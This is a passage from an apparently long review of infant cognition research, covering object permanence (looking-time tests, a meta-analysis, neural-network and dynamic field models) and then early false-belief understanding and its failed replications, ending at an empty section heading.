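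Spelke illustrated the problem with Haith's rule using experiments by Karen Wynn. Infants saw objects on a stage one at a time, while others were hidden, and their looking suggested that they were keeping track of two. Haith proposed that an image of each object might have lingered in the infant's visual system after the object went out of sight. Spelke answered that such images fade at least ten times too quickly in adults to explain the results, and that nobody had found longer-lasting ones in infants. The proposal also didn't cover experiments in which the object stayed hidden for much longer or moved while hidden. Under Haith's rule, an explanation without evidence would still count against the cognitive one.

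Spelke argued that those who appeal to a perceptual process should provide evidence that infants have it, just as those who appeal to knowledge must, and that any theory should account for all the relevant findings. She also warned against relying on infants' failures in insensitive tests. Bogartz and Shinskey had reported that 6-month-olds showed no preference in an experiment on partly hidden objects, but their infants also showed no preference for a new object over an old one when both were in full view. Since the method did not detect this easy visual difference, its failure to detect a harder one proved little.

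This standard suits the dispute better than Haith's rule, but it also demands more of Spelke's side than it may seem to. Rivera and colleagues, Schilling, and Cashon and Cohen provided evidence for the perceptual processes they proposed. Their explanations are limited mainly because they cover only one procedure, while the case for early knowledge of objects also includes other looking tests and reaching in the dark. But combining several experiments does not make them convincing if they share a flaw. If infants tend to look longer at familiar movements, that tendency could lead researchers to falsely attribute knowledge to infants in every experiment whose impossible event resembles the habituation event.

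### Perceptual and conceptual novelty across 76 studies

Combining many experiments can show whether such a flaw is widespread. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combines 76 studies from 33 papers, five of them unpublished. The studies tested 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months on their expectations about objects, such as that an unsupported ball will fall, or about agents, such as that someone will take an efficient path to a goal.

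Kunin and colleagues took three looking times from each study: the last habituation or familiarisation trial, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. The expected event always looks different from what came before. For example, a ball might roll along a new platform and stop on it. If infants look longer at this than at the last familiar trial, they are responding to perceptual novelty. If they look longer still at the unexpected event, in which the ball rolls off the platform and hangs in the air, they are showing the violation-of-expectation effect. The researchers included a study only if its unexpected event looked no newer than its expected event, so that visual novelty alone could not produce the violation-of-expectation effect.

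Both effects were small and about the same size. Infants looked an average of 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the last familiar trial. Researchers often divide such differences by the spread of the looking times to compare studies. On this scale, the violation-of-expectation effect was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37) and the perceptual novelty effect was 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37). The violation-of-expectation effect was in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies.

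The true effect may be smaller, because journals tend to publish positive results. Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of this bias. Less precise studies reported larger violation-of-expectation effects, a common sign of missing negative results, but a different test found no surplus of statistically significant results. Correcting for missing studies reduced the effect from 0.29 to 0.17 with one method and to 0.23 with another. Both estimates are still above zero, so critics are probably wrong to dismiss the whole literature as noise.

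Different factors predicted the size of the two effects. Perceptual novelty had a larger effect in studies that habituated infants than in studies that showed every infant a fixed number of trials, and a larger effect on infants who habituated faster. Neither was true of the violation-of-expectation effect, which was larger in studies of younger infants. Age made no clear difference to the effect of perceptual novelty. If looking longer at an unexpected event were just another response to visual change, we would expect the same factors to predict both effects.

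Kunin and colleagues mainly analyzed the novelty explanation, but their findings also bear on the familiarity explanation. If infants look longer at unexpected events because they haven't finished processing the familiar display, the effect should be larger in infants who have not habituated. In studies with a fixed number of trials, Kunin and colleagues compared infants who would have met a standard habituation criterion with those who would not. The violation-of-expectation effect was almost the same in both groups. It also didn't matter whether the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one or just as new. So the pattern that Cashon and Cohen found with the drawbridge does not seem to be typical of violation-of-expectation experiments.

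It could still be true of the drawbridge, because neither of the original drawbridge papers is among the 33 that Kunin and colleagues analysed, and most of the 33 concern agents rather than hidden objects. Their search also found several papers in which infants preferred the familiar or expected event, but those papers, like many others, did not report all the figures the analysis required. The difference by age is also hard to interpret, because researchers may design simpler experiments for younger infants.

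Evidence that two responses differ also does not establish what either response consists of. Infants who look longer at a floating ball may have a principle about support, or may only have learned what usually happens at the edge of a table. Either would count as an expectation. Kunin and colleagues conclude only that the processes are distinct, "or at least not identical", and suggest that brain imaging could test this more directly. In adults, unexpected events from these experiments did not produce a signal of violated expectation in early visual areas, but activated regions associated with goal-driven attention and with particular kinds of content. Kunin and colleagues also argue that computational models of infant looking, including those that predict the next frame of a video, should represent the two kinds of novelty separately.

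### The case for abandoning the method

Two years before this meta-analysis, Paulus (2022) argued in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that it should not. He compared the method with simpler uses of looking time. When newborns look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, researchers need few assumptions to conclude that they can tell the faces apart. When infants lose interest in one display and regain it when shown another, researchers must also assume that they remember the first. A violation-of-expectation experiment requires the most assumptions, because researchers have to guess which features of a complicated event infants attend to and how infants understand them.

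Paulus thinks there are two problems with inferring knowledge from looking time. People stare at things for many reasons, including fear, desire and disgust, so an infant who looks longer may not be surprised. Even if the infant is surprised, the surprise may not come from the knowledge the researcher has in mind. We could ask an adult why she was looking, or see what she does next, but with an infant in a laboratory we can observe only the looking.

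Paulus also doubts that anyone can check the method against a better measure. Psychologists study intelligence because they see people behave intelligently in everyday life. But researchers have used looking times to credit infants with understanding false beliefs, fairness and social dominance, and infants do not visibly use this understanding. Older children sometimes fail more direct tests of abilities that looking tests attribute to infants. Defenders can reply that the direct tests are too demanding, but Paulus, like Shinskey and Munakata, objects that this reply could excuse any failure. He compares infants, as this research portrays them, to patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can communicate only by moving their eyes.

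His empirical argument relies partly on a mathematical model of habituation by Schöner and Thelen (2006), which reproduces the drawbridge results. The model contains processes of activation and inhibition but nothing that represents a hidden box as a continuing object. It also predicts that small changes in timing, displays or the number of trials can greatly alter the outcome, and it reproduces order effects that had puzzled researchers. The model shows that these looking times do not require knowledge of the box, but not that infants lack this knowledge, since a simulation can match their behaviour through a different process. Choosing between the model and the cognitive explanation would require a new experiment for which they predict different results.

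Kunin and colleagues weaken the part of Paulus's case that treats the findings as unreliable or merely perceptual. His point about the gap between a response and its meaning still holds, because a more precise estimate of an effect does not tell us what causes it. But that point applies less to the hidden box, where an inference need not assume that infants are surprised. If the only difference between two groups is where the box stands, and only one group looks longer at the 180-degree movement, then the position of the box has affected their looking, whatever they feel. Object permanence, unlike social dominance, also appears in how infants search, so researchers can compare looking tests with other behaviour.

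Paulus recommends that psychologists stop using the method and favours measures such as eye tracking, which records where in a scene an infant looks and how her gaze moves. This would help establish whether she has noticed the box, but interpretation would remain a problem, because a gaze towards the place where an object vanished can also have several causes. The pupil measurements by Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that newer measures will not necessarily agree with looking time or with one another. It makes more sense to keep the method for questions where researchers can check its results against other behaviour than to give it up.

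### What a looking difference supports

The conclusion we can draw from a difference in looking time depends on the control condition. If infants look longer at one event than another, we can conclude only that they can tell the events apart. If the difference disappears when the experimenter moves the box out of the way but changes nothing else, the infants' memory of the box probably influenced their looking. The drawbridge experiment provides moderately good evidence of this influence, though the conflicting replications and the missing comparison between groups weaken it. It provides less evidence that infants think the box exists while they cannot see it, rather than only remember where it was.

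Failing to find a preference is weak evidence that infants lack the concept. The studies that Kunin and colleagues combined had about 25 infants each, and small effects are easy to miss in groups of that size.

Baillargeon and colleagues also doubted that forgetting explains why infants of this age don't lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it, since the infants in their study seemed to remember the box for at least 3 seconds, and perhaps for as long as 10. But an infant who searches has to act as well as remember, so a memory that lasts while she watches a screen may not last through a search.

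## Models that explain both the passes and the failures

A theory of object permanence has to explain why the same six-month-old looks longer when a screen seems to pass through a hidden box, yet does not lift a cloth to get the toy under it. Psychologists have proposed several such theories, which differ on whether the infant has the concept. Some imply that the question has no yes-or-no answer.

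### An early concept hidden by other demands

The simplest theory is that the looking tests are right and the search tests are misleading. Munakata and colleagues call this the principle-based account, because it credits infants with a general principle that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. On this account, an infant who remembers that a toy was behind the screen applies the principle, infers that the toy is still there, and can act on that inference. Baillargeon wrote in 1994 that infants who are learning about a physical phenomenon begin with an "all-or-none concept" that leaves out most of the details. Since the looking tests seem to reveal the concept in infants' first few months, some supporters suggest that it is innate.

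On this account, the six-month-old has object permanence, but some other demand of the task stops her from lifting the cloth. If so, infants should do equally well with hidden and visible toys once that obstacle is gone. The towel and button experiments removed one proposed obstacle, the difficulty of combining two actions, and 7-month-olds still did better with visible toys. Supporters can propose another obstacle, such as a lack of motivation to reach for things out of sight. But an infant who has just uncovered a toy at A clearly wants hidden toys, and she may still search at A after watching someone hide the toy at B. Supporters would need to propose a further deficit to explain that error.

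In a better version, infants fail to search because of a general limit on memory, attention or mental resources. Munakata and colleagues concede that such a limit could explain the failures, but they object that the principle itself then explains very little, since that limit is what changes between 4 and 9 months. An infant who has forgotten the toy also has nothing to apply the principle to.

This objection doesn't refute the account, because infants could have the concept early and spend the next few months improving their memory. But in that case, we couldn't predict much about what an infant will do from knowing that she has the concept.

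### A network that learns to expect hidden objects

The alternative that Munakata and colleagues prefer is a graded representation of the hidden object, one whose strength grows with experience. To show how this could work, they built a neural network, a computer model in which simple units activate one another through connections of varying strength. It works in four steps:

1. The network receives an input that represents a simple scene. A barrier moves in from one side, covers a stationary ball, and later moves back. While the barrier covers the ball, the input is the same as it would be without a ball.
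2. The input activates 15 internal units. These units are recurrent, which means that their activity also depends on their own activity a moment earlier. A trace of the ball can therefore persist after the ball has disappeared from the input.
3. The network uses the activity of the internal units to predict the next input.
4. The next input arrives, and a learning rule adjusts the connections to make such predictions more accurate. The researchers treat the size of the error as the counterpart of an infant's longer looking.

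The network learned only from scenes in which a barrier hid a ball and then moved away to reveal it. Nobody programmed it with a rule that objects persist.

The researchers measured the network's sensitivity to the hidden ball by taking how strongly it predicted a ball when one was about to reappear, and subtracting how strongly it predicted one at the same moment when there had never been a ball. Like the no-toy trials in the towel experiment, the subtraction ensures that a network gets no credit for always predicting a ball.

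Sensitivity started near zero and rose gradually over 1,000 rounds of training. At any stage, it was higher when the barrier hid the ball for three time steps than for seven. Similarly, Diamond's infants could tolerate longer delays in the A-not-B task as they grew older. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times from different random starting points and found the same general pattern each time.

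They also isolated the network's representation of the ball by subtracting its internal activity for a scene without the ball from its activity for the same scene with the ball. Early in training, this pattern was clear while the ball was visible and faded when the barrier covered it. With more training, the pattern for the hidden ball came to resemble the pattern for the visible one, though it still weakened as the delay grew. A researcher can therefore measure "strength" in the model without looking at the network's predictions.

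The researchers used a version with 35 objects to test whether the learning was specific to one ball. They withheld five objects during training, and the network later kept track of these almost as well as the familiar ones because the new objects shared features with the old ones.

### Adding a reaching response

To represent reaching, Munakata and colleagues gave the network a second output from the same internal units. Like the first, it predicted what would appear next, but it started learning later and learned at a tenth of the speed. At one stage of training, the first output responded to hidden balls while the second responded only to visible ones. Seven-month-olds show the same pattern in looking and reaching.

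The researchers built the lag between looking and reaching into the model, so the model does not explain it. They suggest that reaching may need a stronger representation because it is more complex, takes more effort, or is less frequent. In an experiment that nobody could do with babies, they waited until the reaching output had just begun to respond to hidden balls, then froze its connections and let the rest of the network keep learning. The reaching output's responses to hidden balls still improved about as much as in a normal network. When they froze the internal representation instead, the reaching output improved less and still did much worse on long disappearances than on short ones. So an infant could begin to search because her representation of the hidden toy has become stronger, even if her ability to reach has not changed.

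Like the habituation model that reproduces the drawbridge results, this one shows that its mechanism can produce the results, but not that infants use it. Munakata and colleagues acknowledge this and describe two other mechanisms that would fit. Looking and reaching might depend on separate representations in different visual pathways, and the one for reaching might develop later. Or a hidden object might change an infant's neural connections in a way that affects how she responds to the next event, without keeping any neurons active. Those changes could be enough to make her look longer, but not to make her search, since nothing prompts her to search. They say they have no evidence favoring their own simulation over these alternatives.

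Gary Marcus, a critic of such networks, objected that this one fails when the barrier comes from the other side or the ball is in a different place. He argued that infants must have the principle itself because they are not so easily confused. Munakata and colleagues reply that they had trained the network on only one kind of event, whereas infants see a great variety. They expect that a more structured network with richer experience would generalise as well as infants do, but their simulation does not test this. Because the simulated network behaves as if it knew a principle without containing one, infants' longer looking does not establish that they have the principle.

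### A worked example of strength and thresholds

Suppose, for illustration only, that an infant's representation of a hidden object has a strength between 0 and 1, and that it grows by 0.1 a month from birth. The infant needs a strength of 0.2 to look longer at an impossible event, 0.5 to reach for an object in the dark, and 0.8 to lift a cover.

| Age | Strength | Looking (0.2) | Reaching in the dark (0.5) | Lifting a cover (0.8) |
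|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3 months | 0.3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 6 months | 0.6 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 9 months | 0.9 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

At 6 months, the infant passes two of the three tests. She first passes the three tests at 2, 5 and 8 months, when her strength reaches 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. None of these is the age at which she acquires the concept, because her strength grows by the same amount every month. A psychologist who knew that her strength was 0.6 could predict all three results, and would learn nothing more by asking whether she "really" has object permanence.

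The auxiliary-demand account can produce the same table. If the infant has the full concept from 2 months, learns to reach accurately at 5 and learns to combine actions at 8, she passes each test at the same age as before. To separate the two accounts, a researcher has to change the strength of the representation without changing the action. Suppose a 6-month-old's representation has a strength of 0.6 for a familiar object and 0.4 for a new one. She should reach in the dark for the familiar object but not for the new one. If only motor skill or problem-solving limits her, she should reach for both equally often, because the reach is the same.

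Shinskey and Munakata ran a test of this kind with 24 infants aged 7 months. They presented each infant with one clay object repeatedly until the infant stopped reaching for it or had seen it 24 times. They then offered either that object or a new one, with the lights on or off. After the infant had looked at the object, a parent briefly held the infant's hands, as in the towel experiment.

| Object | Infants reached when it was visible | Infants reached when it was in the dark |
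|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 39% of trials | 32% of trials |
| New | 88% of trials | 20% of trials |

Infants strongly preferred new objects with the lights on but reached more often for the familiar object in the dark. Of the 24 infants, 13 preferred the familiar object in the dark, 3 preferred the new one, and 8 showed no preference, mostly because they didn't reach at all. These low rates show that real infants don't have sharp thresholds like those in the example. But motor difficulty doesn't easily explain the reversal, and a general liking for the familiar object would have appeared in the light too.

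As Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge, a supporter of the principle-based account can still say that infants know both objects exist in the dark but remember the familiar one better. Their result therefore counts against explanations based on motor skill but not against one based on memory. If memory of a particular object strengthens with experience and determines whether the infant searches, the remaining disagreement is whether she also has a separate, general principle.

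### Graded results in looking tests

Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2014) argue in *Perception of Object Persistence* that infants' looking is graded too, even though looking tests require no reaching. An all-or-none principle might be expected to show fully in such tests. In one experiment they review, the experimenters habituated infants to a ball moving back and forth behind a screen, then removed the screen. The ball now either moved continuously or vanished and reappeared where the screen's edges had been.

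At 6 months, infants looked longer at the interrupted movement, as if it was new to them after seeing the ball travel continuously behind the screen. At 4 months, they looked longer at the continuous movement. But when the screen was only slightly wider than the ball, 4-month-olds responded like the older infants. Their preference changed steadily with the screen's width instead of switching at a particular width. Shortening either the time or the distance the ball was out of sight helped them.

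Bremner and colleagues conclude that infants at first perceive an object as persisting only under limited conditions, and that they need no principle or reasoning to do so. They grant that a nativist could argue that these limits reflect perceptual demands that hide innate knowledge, but they think their own explanation is simpler. The steady change does not by itself show that the representation is graded, because the group's average would also change gradually if each infant switched abruptly at a different width. To show that the representation is graded, researchers would need to find intermediate responses in individual infants.

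### The circularity objection

The graded account risks explaining nothing. If we infer that an infant's representation is weak only from her failure to lift the cloth, we can't use that weakness to explain the failure. And if a theorist is free to set a different threshold for each test, the account can fit any set of ages at which infants pass the tests.

In Pätzold and Liszkowski's pupil experiment, 10-month-olds failed, although many infants of that age lift covers to find hidden objects. To fit this result, a model based on the strength of representations would have to assume that the pupil test needs a stronger representation than lifting a cover does. The effort of acting cannot be the reason, because infants only have to watch in the pupil test.

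Even so, the account makes some predictions that could prove wrong. With one strength and three fixed thresholds, only four of the eight possible combinations of passes and failures can occur. An infant who lifted covers but did not respond in a looking test would be evidence against the account, if the looking test was reliable. Researchers would have to give all three tests to the same infants, because they can't work out each infant's combination from the ages at which different groups pass.

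The best reply is to change the strength of the representation independently of the behaviour, as Shinskey and Munakata did by varying familiarity. They predicted the reversal in advance, partly because recordings from monkeys and people had shown that repeated exposure to something changes the brain activity that represents it. Evidence from adults also supports the idea. Some people who can no longer recognise faces after brain damage still learn a face's correct name faster than an incorrect one. Martha Farah and her colleagues proposed that these patients have a single damaged system, whose weakened representations can support this hidden recognition but not conscious recognition. None of this measures the strength of an infant's representation of a toy under a cloth, but it does make strength more than another name for the behaviour.

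### Dynamic field theory

A different theory, the dynamic field theory of Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), explains the A-not-B error by how infants look, plan, reach and remember, without any representation of the toy as a lasting object. Their paper, *The dynamics of embodiment*, questions the traditional view that the error reveals what infants understand about objects.

The "field" maps each direction in which the infant could reach to a level of activation. When the experimenter draws attention to B, activation rises there and then begins to fade. Earlier reaches to A have left a memory that adds activation at A and fades much more slowly. When she is allowed to move, the infant reaches in the direction that has the most activation.

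To illustrate the theory with invented figures, suppose the cue gives B an activation of 1.0, which halves every second, while memory gives A a steady 0.3. After one second, B has 0.5 and the infant reaches correctly. After two seconds, B has 0.25 and she reaches to A. In an older infant, activation at B might take four seconds to halve, so she would reach correctly even after six seconds. In the full theory, activation also fluctuates at random, which is why infants don't all make the error on the same trial. Older infants avoid the error because activation at B can sustain itself after the cue has gone.

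This explanation doesn't depend on a toy, which fits the finding that infants make the error even when nobody hides one. The theory also implies that very young infants make fewer errors than slightly older ones, because their memory of earlier reaches is too weak to draw them back to A. On Piaget's account, it would be strange for infants to get worse at this task as their object concept develops.

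If dynamic field theory is right, the A-not-B error is not evidence for or against an infant having object permanence. The theory explains where an infant reaches once she is going to reach, but it does not by itself explain why a six-month-old doesn't lift a single cloth covering a toy. Like the neural network, it shows that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the behavior. Infants who have only watched someone hide a toy at A also make the error, so the memory that leads them to reach there cannot come from earlier reaches alone. Looking at A or planning a reach would have to leave a similar memory.

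The theory resembles the graded account in that activation fades over a delay and has to compete with something else. Munakata and colleagues recognise the similarity but put more emphasis on representations that infants learn to form. The familiarity experiment gives this emphasis some support. The infants made the same kind of reach in the dark whichever object they had seen, so a map of reaching directions alone would not lead us to expect a difference. A supporter of the theory could add that familiar objects leave a longer-lasting trace, but the theory would then include information about the object as well as the reach.

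### Representation, identity and permanence

The theories so far either treat looking and searching as signs of a single capacity or explain them without it. Meltzoff and Moore think that infants acquire three different capacities: identity, representation and permanence. Identity is the ability to recognize an object when it returns, and representation is the ability to store information about an object that is out of sight. In their view, an infant has permanence only if she can link her representation of the object to her representation of its location when she can see neither.

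In this model, infants can represent absent objects from birth and begin to identify them by place and movement. If a still object reappears in the same place, or a moving one on the same path, a young infant treats it as the same object even if its appearance has changed. The infant can also learn to look ahead to where a moving object will reappear.

An infant can learn that objects continue to exist out of sight once she can recognise a returning object as the same one. If she took every returning ball to be a new ball, she would have no reason to wonder where the old one had been. When she recognises the ball, she can conclude after it returns that it was there all along. With more experience, she draws this conclusion as soon as the ball disappears, and can then search for it. She has to learn this separately for each kind of disappearance, which would explain why the way someone hides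 a toy affects whether she finds it.

On this view, the six-month-old who looks longer at the screen may have representation and identity but not yet permanence, at least for objects under cloths. Her failure to search is then evidence of a gap in her understanding rather than difficulty acting on it. But some infants of 5 months reach for silent objects in the dark, months before they lift covers, which is a problem for the theory. Meltzoff and Moore could reply that darkness is another kind of disappearance, and that infants understand permanence in the dark first. This reply fits their theory, but it risks circularity in the same way as a threshold that a theorist chooses after seeing the results.

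The neural network learned only to predict that a ball would reappear. Under Meltzoff and Moore's definition, success at that task would not amount to object permanence, however strong the network's internal representation became. Munakata and colleagues claim only an implicit understanding, and leave open when infants develop the explicit understanding that an adult can state.

An experiment could distinguish between the two theories by giving infants different kinds of practice. If search depends on the strength of an object's representation, practice with a particular toy should help an infant find that toy, however it disappears. If search instead depends on understanding a kind of disappearance, watching many toys vanish under a moving cover and reappear should help an infant find a new toy that vanishes that way, but not one that a hand carries under the cover.

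## Implicit and explicit competence in false-belief tests

Psychologists disagree about when children understand that other people can be wrong, for much the same reason that they disagree about object permanence. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* opens with a version of the usual test, a short story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. An experimenter then asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. Children begin to give the right answer, the blue cupboard, at about age 4. Most 3-year-olds choose the green cupboard, where the chocolate really is.

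The test works only because Maxi's belief is false. If he knew where his chocolate was, a child could answer correctly by giving its actual location, without considering what Maxi believed. For this reason, psychologists treated passing the test as a milestone in theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to oneself and others.

When experimenters began to measure where children looked, they found signs of success much earlier, by 2005 in children as young as 15 months. Leslie (2005), in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, noticed that this raised puzzles like those about infants' understanding of solid objects. In both cases, children seem to show knowledge by where they look before they can show it in another way. But the harder false-belief test requires children to answer a question rather than reach for an object, so poor motor skill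 is unlikely to explain why they fail it.

### The gaze experiments

Clements and Perner (1994) acted out a story of this kind and, before asking the usual question, wondered aloud where the character would look and watched the children's eyes. Of the children aged at least 2 years 11 months, 88% looked towards where the character had left the object, while 77% of the younger children looked towards where it really was. *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues, 2022) reports that the children who correctly looked towards where the character had left the object still gave the wrong answer aloud.

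Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used a false-belief test that required no language. Infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then reach into that box twice more. The toy then moved by itself while she either watched or could not see. In one condition, it slid from the green box to a yellow one while a closed panel blocked her view. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and stopped, and the experimenters timed how long the infant looked.

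Infants looked longer when the woman reached into the yellow box, where the toy really was, than when she reached into the green one. If they had expected people to search where things really are, they should have found the reach into the green box strange. Across four conditions, in which she believed truly or falsely that the toy was in one box or the other, infants looked longer when her reach did not match her belief (F(1,48) = 31.24, p < .0001). The result also held for the two false-belief conditions alone. Each of the 56 infants saw only one ending, so there were only seven infants in each of the eight groups. A few unusual infants can strongly affect the results in groups that small, and the researchers had excluded four others because their looking times were extreme.

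The infants may also not have understood that the woman had a false belief. An infant who thinks only that the woman doesn't know where the toy is, and that people who don't know usually search in the wrong place, would also look longer when the woman searches in the right one. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) raised this problem in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* and designed an experiment to avoid it.

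Infants aged 25 months saw short films in which a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watched from behind a panel with a window above each box. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and she reached through the window above the box that held the ball. After two such films, the infants saw one in which a ringing phone made her turn away while the puppet carried the ball off. When she turned back, the windows lit up again, and an eye tracker recorded where each infant looked first. Because the ball was in neither box, infants could not simply look at it, and those who merely expected the woman to be wrong had no reason to prefer either window.

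In one version, the woman should have thought that the ball was in the right-hand box, and in the other, that it was in the left-hand box. Of the 20 infants, 17 looked first at the window that matched her belief (p = .003). The researchers had excluded 11 other infants who did not look at the correct window during the second film, when the woman still knew where the ball was. If an infant isn't trying to predict the reach, her gaze can't show which belief she would base a prediction on.

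### Four readings of a correct look

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a child might look at the right place and then name the wrong one. The table lists four, each with a prediction that could count against it.

| Reading | Why gaze and answer differ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full concept, masked | The child attributes the false belief, but the question makes other demands on her | Easier questions let younger children pass, and infants treat beliefs much as adults do |
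| Weaker form of the same representation | Her representation of the belief can guide her eyes but not her answer | Strengthening it improves gaze first and answers later |
| Separate, limited system | A fast system guides gaze, and a slower one guides answers | Gaze goes wrong for some kinds of belief, even in adults |
| No belief attribution | She responds to novelty, or to her own memory of the object | Similar events without a person produce the same looks |

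In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie (2016) defend a version of the masked-concept reading. They think people attribute their own beliefs to others by default, and must inhibit this tendency in order to attribute a false belief. A 3-year-old might therefore represent Maxi's belief correctly but fail to select it. Southgate and colleagues suggest that the child may also misunderstand the question, taking "where" to be about the chocolate rather than what Maxi will do.

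*Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* gives several reasons to doubt that such demands explain the whole delay. Skills such as planning and self-control correlate with success in false-belief tasks, but they don't account for all the differences between children. Children also come to understand false belief through a regular series of steps, even when researchers match the tasks for difficulty. Children who hear more talk about mental states pass earlier. A defender of the task-demands explanation could reply that such talk helps children understand the question, but this doesn't explain the series of steps.

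Infants may not treat beliefs as adults do. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced one person with another in a looking test with 16-month-olds. The infants expected the second person to share the first person's belief, whether it was true or false. Adults treat a belief as belonging to a particular person and don't assume that a stranger has made the same mistake. The result is hard to reconcile with a full concept of belief, and it leaves open whether the infants were tracking anyone's belief at all.

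The weaker-representation reading extends the graded account of object permanence to other minds. A child's representation of Maxi's belief would compete with her stronger knowledge of where the chocolate is. On this reading, infants who do well on gaze tests should also tend to do well on later spoken ones. The evidence is mixed. According to *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, one study found that gaze at 18 months predicted whether children could say at age 4 where someone would search, but not whether they could say what someone would think was in a box. Another study, reviewed by Kaltefleiter and colleagues, found no relation between early and later performance. Even a strong relation would fit the masked-concept reading equally well. Researchers could separate the two readings by varying how often a child sees Maxi use the blue cupboard while keeping the question the same.

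Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed the separate, fast system. As *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes their account, infants "register" another person's belief without representing it as a belief. They can follow where someone last encountered an object, but not the subtler ways a person can be mistaken. The explicit system develops in the preschool years with language and self-control, and adults still use the fast one.

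This account makes the risky prediction that adults' gaze will fail on some tests where their answers succeed. Low and Watts (2013) reported this pattern for beliefs about an object's identity, as when someone mistakes one object for another. But Scott and Baillargeon (2009) reported that 18-month-olds succeeded on a test of beliefs about identity. If infants can follow such beliefs, the fast system is less limited than Apperly and Butterfill supposed.

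### Explaining the looks without beliefs

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that infants could produce these results without attributing beliefs to others. In *False belief in infancy* (Heyes, 2014), she reviewed more than 20 experiments and explained their results by low-level novelty, which is how much the colours, shapes and movements in the final event differ from those the infant remembers.

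The infants who looked longer when the woman reached into the yellow box had already seen her reach towards the green box three times, so the yellow reach was new. In other conditions, infants had just watched the toy move towards the yellow box, which made a reach in that direction less novel. But the toy also moved towards the yellow box in the condition where the woman falsely believed it was in the green one, which is a difficulty for the novelty explanation. Heyes suggests that the woman's sudden reappearance distracted the infants and made them forget this movement.

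She explains the eye-tracking result in a similar way. The ringing and the woman's turn away may have distracted the infants while the puppet moved the ball, so they looked to where they remembered last seeing it. In both versions, the woman also last saw it there, so infants would look at the same window whether they relied on their own memory or on the woman's belief.

Heyes's explanation relies heavily on infants forgetting the right event each time. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* tested this directly and found no association between infants' susceptibility to distraction and their gaze in a false-belief task. This is evidence against the explanation, though weak evidence if the gaze measure is unreliable, because an unreliable measure correlates poorly with other measures.

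A better test gives two groups of infants different experiences and then shows them the same event. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes an experiment in which Senju and colleagues did this with blindfolds. Some 18-month-olds wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked identical but was see-through. Both groups then watched a woman put on the same kind of blindfold before a puppet removed an object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one expected her to search where the object had been. Both groups saw the same final event, so its novelty cannot explain the difference.

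The infants' behavior still has a simpler explanation than belief. They may have known when the woman could see, and followed a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon rejected this explanation, partly because infants in their other experiments predicted where someone would search after she had inferred an object's location without seeing it disappear. One belief that can draw on several sources of information is simpler than a separate rule for each source. Tests in which a person infers the location are more informative than another version of the Maxi story, because someone who used only the "last saw" rule would get them wrong.

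### The replications

These readings depend on the original result being reliable. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) showed the original films to 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. Southgate and Csibra themselves worked on the replication. After exclusions for inattention and similar problems, 90 toddlers remained. Only 49 of them (54%) looked first to the correct side in the second film, when the woman knew where the ball was. In the final film, only 22 of those 49 looked to the side that matched her false belief.

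The original experiment may have had the same problem. Of the 31 infants with usable data, 20 passed the second film. If all 31 had looked left or right at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Passing that film was therefore not good evidence that an infant was predicting the woman's reach. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the high score in the final film may have been due to chance, and that researchers should stop citing the 2007 result as evidence that toddlers attribute false beliefs.

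One film per child is very little data, so Kaltefleiter and colleagues used a different task with 12 false-belief trials. They tested the same 185 children at ages 2, 3 and 4, although many missed at least one session. The children anticipated an animal's goal, but their combined score on the false-belief trials did not exceed chance at any age. They did better than chance when the animal believed the object was in the last place it had been, and worse than chance when the animal believed it was in the first. We would expect roughly this pattern if children looked to where the object last was and ignored the animal's belief. The second kind of trial also strains memory more, but that alone should lower scores only to chance.

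Looking-time experiments have not fared much better. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, could not reproduce the finding that 18-month-olds form specific expectations from a false belief. They had more success with a test of helping. An experimenter left a toy tiger in a box, and someone moved it to another box without her seeing. She then tugged at the first box, which was locked. Of 94 infants, 59 went to the box that now contained the tiger. They may have understood that she believed it was still in the first box, or only that she didn't know where it was. Powell and colleagues suggest that infants of this age may track whether people know something without tracking what they believe.

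ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, used gaze to test that simpler ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' anticipatory looks when a person knew something and when she did not. The 703 adults distinguished the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so as predicted. In February 2026, Lancaster University's repository listed the paper as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. The toddler result conflicts with Powell and colleagues' suggestion, unless helping reveals something that anticipatory looking does not.

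### Null results and missing concepts

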